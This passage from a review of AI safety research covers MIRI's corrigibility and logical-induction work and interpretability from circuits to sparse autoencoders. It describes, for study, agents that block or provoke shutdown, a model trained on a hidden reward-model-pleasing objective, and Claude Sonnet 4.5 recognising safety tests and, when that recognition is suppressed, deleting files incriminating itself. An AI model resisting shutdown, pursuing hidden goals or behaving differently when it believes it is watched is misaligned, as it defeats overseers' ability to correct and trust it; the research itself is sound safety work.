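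Soares and Fallenstein wanted engineers to know exactly what problem a system should solve and why the one they had built would solve it. Nobody could explain before a system existed why it would work, but people could start defining the problem immediately.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a player's next move does not follow necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to search, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify trusting any shortcut without first understanding the tree. They wanted a similar in-principle solution for general intelligence. Chess is easier, though, because its rules define winning, and nobody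 has comparable rules for acting well in the world.

One of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems was to find a general theory of what would happen if a program chose differently. They knew of no satisfactory one. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice, so the agent would do better to cooperate.

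"Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" focuses on problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems. It omits program verification, which it describes as crucial, mainly because many people were already working on it.

Yudkowsky explained this kind of research in 2018 with a fictional dialogue, set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. A sceptic wants to point a rocket at the Moon and steer along the way. A mathematician replies that such a rocket would miss, and that nobody knows which path would work. She calls this the "rocket alignment problem". Her institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. She doesn't expect anyone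 to reach the Moon by cannon, but anyone who could plot a course there would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

The analogy explains well why an unrealistic problem can be worth solving. It is persuasive partly because readers already know that a theory of motion exists and that it works for rockets. Nobody knows whether intelligence has an equally compact theory. Newton could also check his theory against the observed movements of the Moon and planets. The analogy also doesn't suggest that theory becomes useful quickly, since people landed on the Moon 282 years after Newton published his laws in 1687.

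The dialogue also doesn't explain why engineers couldn't learn from failed launches. The inventors of the bicycle didn't need a theory of balance, because they could fall off and try again. MIRI argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI system could resist correction, so people might not get a second attempt. Much of the case for theory depends on this claim.

### Corrigibility: an agent that accepts correction

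An agent that maximises almost any measure of success has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for agents without this incentive. They called an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and ensures that any new agents it builds are also corrigible.

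They studied a small version of the problem with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function U_N, which gives each outcome a score in normal operation, but it may contain mistakes. Another function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that gives the agent reason to:

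- shut down if the programmers press the button;
- make no attempt to prevent the press;
- make no attempt to cause the press;
- build only new agents that also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise maximise U_N.

The obvious solution is to use U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can block the button, which lowers its utility by 1.

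leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

block the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent blocks the button. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 15, and the agent can get 20 by making sure someone presses it. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens more generally when the reward for shutdown is too low or too high. They pointed out that an agent with too high a reward might do harm on purpose to make its programmers shut it down.

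They then examined a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference, which adds a correction to U_S:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E is an expected value. The correction makes the two cases equally valuable on average, whatever the agent does first. The agent then shuts down when the programmers press the button, and it will not give anything up just to change the chance that they do.

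This version also fails, because the correction compensates the agent for anything it would lose under U_S. An agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, for example, will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stops when the programmers press the button.

The agent also makes its first choice as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or build a small arm that presses the button on tails. If it has built the arm and the button remains unpressed, the coin must have landed heads. The agent therefore calculates

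watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

and builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. A more powerful agent could have a reason to arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all five requirements, and suspected that no simple combination of the two functions would. They wanted a small model for studying correction, and did not expect to attach a shutdown button to a real system. They thought the eventual framework would probably look nothing like theirs.

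The paper's mathematics is simple. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a post explaining the paper, emphasises that the results follow straightforwardly from assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. The paper is valuable because it states the problem precisely and shows why an attractive solution fails. An engineer about to use utility indifference would want to know this, but in 2015 nobody had a system that needed it.

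### Logical induction: probabilities for unproved statements

A person can know what a computer program does at each step and still be unsure what it will output, because they haven't had time to work it out. Probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty badly. If A implies B, a consistent reasoner must consider B at least as likely as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it in the logician's sense. A consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

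*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A reasoner sets new prices every day while a slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

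They found an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that many desirable properties follow from it. For example, a logical inductor learns to recognise patterns of provable statements. Suppose a computer can quickly write out an endless list of theorems, and new theorems on the list keep appearing at prices below 90 cents. A trader could buy a share in one of these, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and then buy another. Holding only one unproved share at a time would limit the trader's risk, but the profits would grow without end. The definition rules this out, so the prices of new theorems must approach $1 as the list goes on, often long before anyone proves them.

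If nobody has an efficient way to guess the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

Logical induction succeeded more fully than the work on corrigibility, because Garrabrant and colleagues constructed what they were looking for. They called it only a partial solution to the wider problem, however. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable (2024)*, a later theory paper, calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on this kind of uncertainty.

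Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". The algorithm is extremely slow, nobody can compute in general how long its probabilities take to become accurate, and it has no method for selecting what to reason about next. They hoped that relating practical shortcuts to an ideal method that provably behaves well would help scientists design reliable systems. They also thought that economists and game theorists could already use logical inductors in models that assume perfect reasoners.

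Garrabrant and colleagues' precedent was Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly. It combines the predictions of many hypotheses, rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, and these ideas are now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues cited surveys of successful practical methods published in 1999 and 2000, about 35 years after Solomonoff's theory, but they wrote only that such methods "can be derived" from it. If the inventors of those methods never used Solomonoff's work, the 35 years were not a delay between the theory and its application.

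### Use-inspired research or the linear model?

Stokes would probably have called MIRI's work use-inspired basic research, since MIRI wanted both fundamental understanding and safe AI. MIRI also chose which problems to study based on that practical aim. The work fits Julian Huxley's 1934 definition of basic research even better, because its practical objective was distant.

A statistician could still label the two results differently. *Corrigibility* addresses a specific practical problem, so someone could call it applied research. *Logical Induction* has possible applications in economics, mathematics and AI, and looks much more like basic research. Both came from the same institute and the same agenda, and Nate Soares co-wrote both. Both seem closer to basic research when judged by the OECD's question about how soon people could apply the results.

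Calling agent foundations "use-inspired" also obscures a difference from Pasteur's work. Pasteur could test his explanation of what spoiled the alcohol on the next batch, whereas a theorem about an idealised agent can be correct even if no real system ever resembles that agent.

This matters because the most capable systems turned out to be large language models, which developers train on text and on feedback about their answers, rather than programs that maximise a utility function someone wrote down. A trained model contains no explicit U_N that a programmer could combine with U_S, so the equation for utility indifference doesn't directly apply to it. A defender can reply that a trained system may still come to pursue goals and would then have the same reason to resist shutdown. In that case the five requirements would remain relevant even if the equation did not.

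One can also see the agenda as the linear model in practice. Theorists define the problem, engineers later build the systems, and in the meantime the theorists learn little from engineering. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that much of their research was meant to ensure that "theoretical understanding comes first".

But MIRI's researchers did not believe that theory always comes first. They wrote that application had preceded theory in many cases, and they feared that engineers might build a superintelligent system the same way, using methods they didn't understand. Such a system would be unlikely to share human interests. If AI had depended on new basic knowledge in the way Bush described, nobody could have built a dangerous system before the theory was ready, and MIRI would have had less to worry about. MIRI wanted people to follow the order of the linear model because it didn't expect them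 to do so by default.

The work can therefore be use-inspired and still follow the linear model, since Stokes's category describes why people do research and the linear model describes the order in which they do it. A funder probably has more reason to care about the order, because it affects how soon researchers can discover that they are studying the wrong thing.

### MIRI's change of strategy

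In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to new research directions that involved much more engineering, though it continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer effort had "largely failed".

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Some of its staff had found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) added that it had become relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

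MIRI concluded that the theory would take too long, not that engineers could manage without it. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Research that needs 20 years would be useful under the 2014 assumption but too late under the 2023 median. MIRI did not expect to speed up the research enough, so it tried to gain more time for it.

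Some people disagreed with the decision, including MIRI's Lisa Thiergart, who argued in a footnote to the update that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, including theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations.

MIRI said that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. abramdemski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated it. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision and then on applications for grants and jobs, and by August he had not yet secured funding. Losing its institutional home can delay a small field's results regardless of how hard the theorems are.

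MIRI continued to raise money, but mainly for other work. MIRI (2025) described its current purpose as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. It set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser in six years and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Its 2026 updates cover a channel for AI news and analysis, a workshop on technical governance, and a memo on China's statements about international cooperation.

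### Work that AI systems could take over

AI systems that prove theorems could speed up some of this research more than the rest. *Logical Induction* runs to more than 120 pages, much of it proofs, and a system that could find or check those proofs would save a great deal of work. Most of the proofs in *Corrigibility* take only a few lines. The difficulty was deciding what a safe agent should do, such as how much effort to spend preserving its shutdown mechanism, and a faster prover would not settle that.

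Soares and Fallenstein anticipated part of this problem. They thought people who already understood an ideal method of reasoning could ask an intelligent system for better approximations to it. Asking for "good ways to revise how confident you are" before anyone had a theory of probability, they thought, would be much harder. This partly supports Vladimir_Nesov's argument that people should start long projects and let AI systems finish them, but it also implies that people have to make enough progress on their own to ask the right question.

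### Replies to the charge that nobody has used it

Critics often complain that nobody has used agent foundations to make a real AI system safer. Its defenders can reply that MIRI never promised an early use. Both papers describe their models as impractical, and Soares and Fallenstein accepted the risk that the work would prove irrelevant because they thought making no preparations would be riskier.

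This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks MIRI broke a promise, but it doesn't tell a funder how to recognise failure. The 2014 agenda suggests a better test, which is whether progress on one problem helps to solve others. It listed assigning probabilities to logical statements as an open problem, and Garrabrant and colleagues made substantial progress on it within two years with logical induction. The agenda also predicted that other problems, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, would require a theory of logical uncertainty. If logical induction helped to solve those problems, that would be evidence of cumulative progress, even if it had no practical use.

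A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update offered a different defence, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment. Many of them had similar starting points, so the commenter considered the lack of a solution weak evidence that the problem was too hard. They also argued that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. The point about numbers is good, but the historical examples are weaker because they are all successes and all three men had observations to explain. Darwin had also worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing *On the Origin of Species*.

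In a 2025 discussion of the fundraiser, a MIRI employee said that, in their personal opinion, the team had been a clear success and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Such influence is real but hard to trace. Project Hindsight had the same trouble tracing science that engineers had learned from textbooks. An engineer who trains a model to accept correction may have absorbed the idea from *Corrigibility* without reading it, or thought of it independently, and the finished model would look the same either way.

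## Interpretability from 2020 to 2025: what understanding contributed to use

Unlike MIRI's theorists, interpretability researchers have always had real systems to examine. They can propose an explanation of a network's behaviour, alter the network and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. In some cases, one can therefore tell whether people understood a network before they did something useful with it, and whether they needed that understanding.

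One well-documented line of work began with a 2020 study of neurons in an image classifier. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, used a tool that grew out of this work to check a model before release. This summary follows the linear model's order of understanding, then a tool, then a use, but some of the links are weaker than that order suggests.

### The circuits programme

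A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights, so nobody chooses what a neuron responds to.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying neural networks as biologists study cells, by looking very closely at small parts. At OpenAI, they spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out algorithms that people can understand. The third was that similar features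 and circuits form in different networks, though they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

Their evidence for neurons that detect curves was much better. They generated images that made such a neuron respond strongly, and the images contained curves. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle began to. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

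Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called "polysemantic", and they make circuits difficult to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues found a possible reason why such neurons exist. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread this car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

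In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wanted people to judge interpretability research as natural science, by whether its claims about a network are true. They observed that the field more often asked whether a method was useful. They also noted that microscopes languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made them an important scientific tool. A forum post linked the essay to Olah's belief that machine learning should seek understanding first and foremost. Judged by this essay alone, the circuits programme belongs in Bohr's quadrant.

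### Superposition in toy networks

Two years later Olah, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote a paper with a more practical aim. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that much of their interest in superposition came from wanting to make claims about the safety of AI systems, such as that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Tests can't establish this, but if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it has no circuit for deception.

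Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes those features hard to list. Elhage and colleagues described a layer's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates some interference between features.

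"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using very small networks trained on artificial data with hand-chosen features. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

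A simple calculation shows why the features have to be rare. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. Reading the activity along each direction gives

feature 1: cos 0° = 1

features 2 and 5: cos 72° ≈ 0.31

features 3 and 4: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and then set negative results to zero. That leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others, so the network identifies the right feature but underestimates its strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same underestimation.

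If features 1 and 3 are both present, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero after the subtraction. Feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and ends up at 0.31. The network's output therefore indicates that only feature 2 is present, when in fact only features 1 and 3 are.

If each of the five features is independently present 10% of the time, two or more occur together in about 8% of cases. If each is present half the time, this rises to 81%, and the pentagon is useless.

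Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results applied to real networks. But the toy networks reproduced the mixture of single-meaning and multiple-meaning neurons that researchers had already seen in real ones. Elhage and colleagues suggested three ways to deal with superposition: building models without it, finding the feature directions after training, or combining the two. Finding the directions after training looked like a standard problem called sparse coding, but on a scale that would make it a major engineering challenge.

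### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers took up sparse coding within a year. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They recorded the activity of a layer as the model processed text, then trained a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent that activity as a combination of a few features.

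If x is the list of numbers that describes the layer's activity, the autoencoder calculates

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the table M is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each number in c is either zero or the strength of one feature. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding up the results gives x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. In the smaller model, x had 512 numbers, so an autoencoder with twice as many features would describe it with 1,024 strengths, most of them zero.

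Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths in c multiplied by a constant α. Suppose α is 0.1. A perfect reconstruction that uses 20 features with a total strength of 8 has a loss of 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. One with an error of 0.2 that uses two features with a total strength of 3 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training favours the second, even though it is less accurate.

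Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of each direction so that training could not reduce the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people, so this needed a separate test. A language model read some passages in which a feature was active and described the feature. It then used its description to predict how active the feature would be in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity. Among the first five features from an early layer, one described as the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, one described as legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

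On average, the features scored far higher than individual neurons or directions from older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues thought the autoencoders might work less well there, or later features might just be harder to describe from the text that activates them.

They also checked that the features affected the model's output. One feature was active on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's".

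A month later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported similar work on a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, the method decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling to customers. The programmer Willison (2024) described the result as millions of understandable features and picked out several connected with flattery, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise.

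The theory of superposition came before these autoencoders and helped to motivate them. It explained why studying single neurons had disappointed people and why a dictionary with more features than neurons might do better. But the researchers didn't have to invent the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces sparse autoencoders to work on sparse coding published from 1996 onwards. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that a group applied sparse coding to a language model in 2021. That was after *Zoom In* had described superposition but before the toy networks demonstrated it, so the 2022 theory can't have been strictly necessary for the tool. The theory probably did more to persuade people that the tool was worth a large investment.

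### Google DeepMind's test

By 2025 researchers had made sparse autoencoders much larger and better at reconstruction, but it was unclear what they were useful for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that if the method was going to help with ambitious safety goals, it should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and chose detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful.

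The usual tool for this is a linear probe. A researcher collects examples of harmful and harmless requests, records the model's internal activity for each, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe then scores a new request by how far the resulting activity lies along that direction. Researchers popularised probes in the mid-2010s, according to Barez and colleagues, well before the work on toy networks.

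Smith and colleagues expected probes that use sparse autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar data than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the model's activity, including accidental differences between the two sets of examples it is trained to tell apart. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on such differences.

The probes were trained on 4,046 requests, validated on 1,014, and tested on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for something like a list of synonyms. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training set.

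Smith and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

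Another experiment suggested that the autoencoders discarded information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activity x, its score fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data.

It's hard to say what this implies about the theory. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would be the wrong tool. Or the autoencoder may have failed to find concepts that are there. Smith and colleagues guessed that both were partly true. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues later tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). That makes it more plausible that the tool failed, although artificial data may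 differ from a real model's activity in ways that matter.

The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues with their own experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by spotting questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe too. The comparison therefore understates what the autoencoders contributed.

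But simpler methods might have found the same problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data, and got similar results without autoencoders. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about that research, describes promising results that repeatedly misled the researchers and disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with.

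Smith and colleagues cited some favourable evidence, a study by Anthropic researchers in which autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. They still concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, and gave fundamental research on them a lower priority. They kept using autoencoders as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour.

Smith and colleagues built a nearly perfect probe for detecting harmful requests without first knowing what its direction meant or how the model used it, and without a complete list of the model's features. They did need the direction to exist, which fits the idea that networks represent features as directions, but a researcher can discover whether it exists by trying a probe.

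### The auditing game

A linear probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so they might be more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated judges that developers use in training. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing the goal or how the model had been trained. Three teams found the goal, using between them sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The team that failed could send messages to the model but had no access to its internal activity or training data.

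The game is better evidence than a demonstration in which the researchers already know the answer. But the successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so their success doesn't show how much each contributed. Four teams and one model are also a small sample. The autoencoders existed before the audit, and the teams used them to search for leads. They didn't have to explain the whole model first, or list all its features as Elhage and colleagues had hoped to do.

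### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The clearest practical use so far came from a problem with safety tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It behaved very well, but it increasingly remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, which left open how it would behave when it thought a situation was real.

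Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the model's safety assessment, describes an audit of the model's internal activity. Anthropic believed this was the first such audit of a leading language model before release. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared the finished model with a version from earlier in the same stage of training. In the test scenarios, several of the features whose activity had increased most related to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text.

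The researchers then tried suppressing this recognition. They chose ten autoencoder features and four directions that they found by a simpler method, comparing pairs of prompts. For one pair, they recorded the model's activity h at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and again at the end of "The following is a real scenario." The difference gave them a direction v:

v = h(fictional) − h(real)

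As the model worked through a test, they subtracted a multiple s of this direction from its activity at every step:

h′ = h − s·v

This should make the model treat the scenario as more real. They did the same with the autoencoder features, using each feature's direction as v. The results depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Responses in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, after suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model |
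|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with a temptation | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | At most a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

The figure of 8–9% comes from the 100 invented scenarios. Most directions produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of these scenarios or in none.

In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguished testing from conversation, the model did some routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this as a sign that recognising a test might affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

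Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%, and Anthropic attributed only part of this improvement to the model recognising the tests. Even with this recognition suppressed, the finished model behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 on these tests, and on financial crimes suppression made no difference. Suppression had a larger effect on the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the tests.

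The rise to 8–9% could have several other explanations, one being that altering the model's activity damaged its reasoning. To check this, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other autoencoder features, and the model took no misaligned actions. That makes general damage less likely, but Anthropic acknowledged that in the scenario with the files, the original intervention might have made the model carry out every available action without considering ethics.

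The directions might also have combined the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well. Subtracting such a direction would make the model behave worse even if recognising tests had no effect on its behaviour. This seems unlikely, because the prompts for the four simple directions didn't mention good or bad conduct, but Anthropic could not rule it out.

The tests also had weaknesses. The invented scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned how to behave specifically in such scenarios. The researchers also adjusted the strength of suppression by trial and error to get a visible effect. The 8–9% figure is the largest result from 14 directions, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

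Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered when nobody altered them. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model and tried to use the activity of four features to predict which were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

Understanding and tools both contributed here, but not in a simple order. The first clue was behaviour that anyone could see in the model's answers. The autoencoder then made the suspicion more specific by showing that ideas of fakeness were becoming more active inside the model. The theory of superposition had helped to motivate the autoencoder.

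But the suppression itself also worked with directions computed from pairs of short prompts, which requires no autoencoder or theory of superposition. Researchers had done similar arithmetic on word representations before the circuits programme began, such as subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" to get roughly "queen". Anthropic's researchers had to know that directions can carry meaning, but not how the model stores millions of features or detects that it is being tested. They wrote that they did not yet understand the mechanism. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later cited the case to argue for more pragmatic research.

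### Developers' use in 2026

Anthropic has continued to examine its models' internal activity. Its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. At the time, this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Another Anthropic system card describes how researchers monitored the activity of a model's features while investigating its deception by omission. It also has a section on suppressing the model's representations of being tested, so Anthropic has used the technique from Sonnet 4.5 more than once.

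These uses made interpretability part of decisions about real products, but they don't show whether it makes those products safer than other methods would. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and thought it unclear whether current methods were suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the international statement of research priorities by Bengio and colleagues, also described interpretability's unique practical value as unclear.

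A direct comparison would help. Two teams could look for hidden problems in a model with the same time and money, one by suppressing the model's recognition of tests and the other by making the tests more realistic. Anthropic concluded from Sonnet 4.5 that developers need to do both.

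## The dispute over curiosity and usefulness, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2025, interpretability researchers disagreed openly about whether to keep trying to understand whole neural networks or to use whatever methods already worked. A year earlier, a group of researchers had proposed in a LessWrong post that people in AI safety avoid this choice by doing more of what Stokes called use-inspired basic research. The practical aim would be to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

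### A safety case as the aim of basic research

The group divided AI safety work by its goals and its way of solving problems. Applied researchers look for an immediate solution to a specific problem, even if it works nowhere else, such as a new way to train models on human feedback or a test that examines only a model's outputs. Basic researchers look for general knowledge, often with no deadline. The group classed agent foundations and the superposition hypothesis from interpretability as basic research. They called the division a useful fiction, since much work fits both categories. Like the OECD, they found it easier to classify single projects than whole agendas.

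They thought governments and companies favoured applied work because regulators wanted audits as soon as possible and companies had to release competitive products. They worried that applied methods alone could not support a strong claim about a very capable system.

Nuclear power was their model. American regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that, in theory, its core will suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate this by working out which failures could lead to damage and how likely each one is. Suppose a cooling pump fails once every ten years, the backup then fails to start one time in 100, and the operators then fail to fix the problem one time in 20. The frequency of damage by this route is

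0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per year

or once in 20,000 years.

Engineers can do this because they know enough physics to estimate each figure and to notice when one cause, such as a flood, could disable both pumps. AI developers have much less knowledge to work from. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss one deception in 100. Both will miss the same deception one time in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but it could be one time in 100 if the same tricks fool both. Nobody has a theory of deception in AI models that would settle which figure is closer.

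The group concluded that nobody could yet make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced and risky system, and wanted basic researchers to work on whatever was missing. For example, a safety case that has to hold in many settings needs more general theory. To show how far a safety case's conclusion depends on its assumptions, researchers have to state those assumptions precisely.

The group borrowed an idea from Peter Galison, who studied how physicists and engineers worked together on radio equipment during the Second World War. The physicists saw the equipment as an application of their theory and the engineers saw it as a design problem, but they could cooperate without agreeing on this. The group hoped that safety cases would bring together basic researchers, applied researchers and policymakers in the same way.

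They also sorted basic research by whether applied researchers can easily see its relevance, which they called legibility, and by whether it is oriented towards AI safety:

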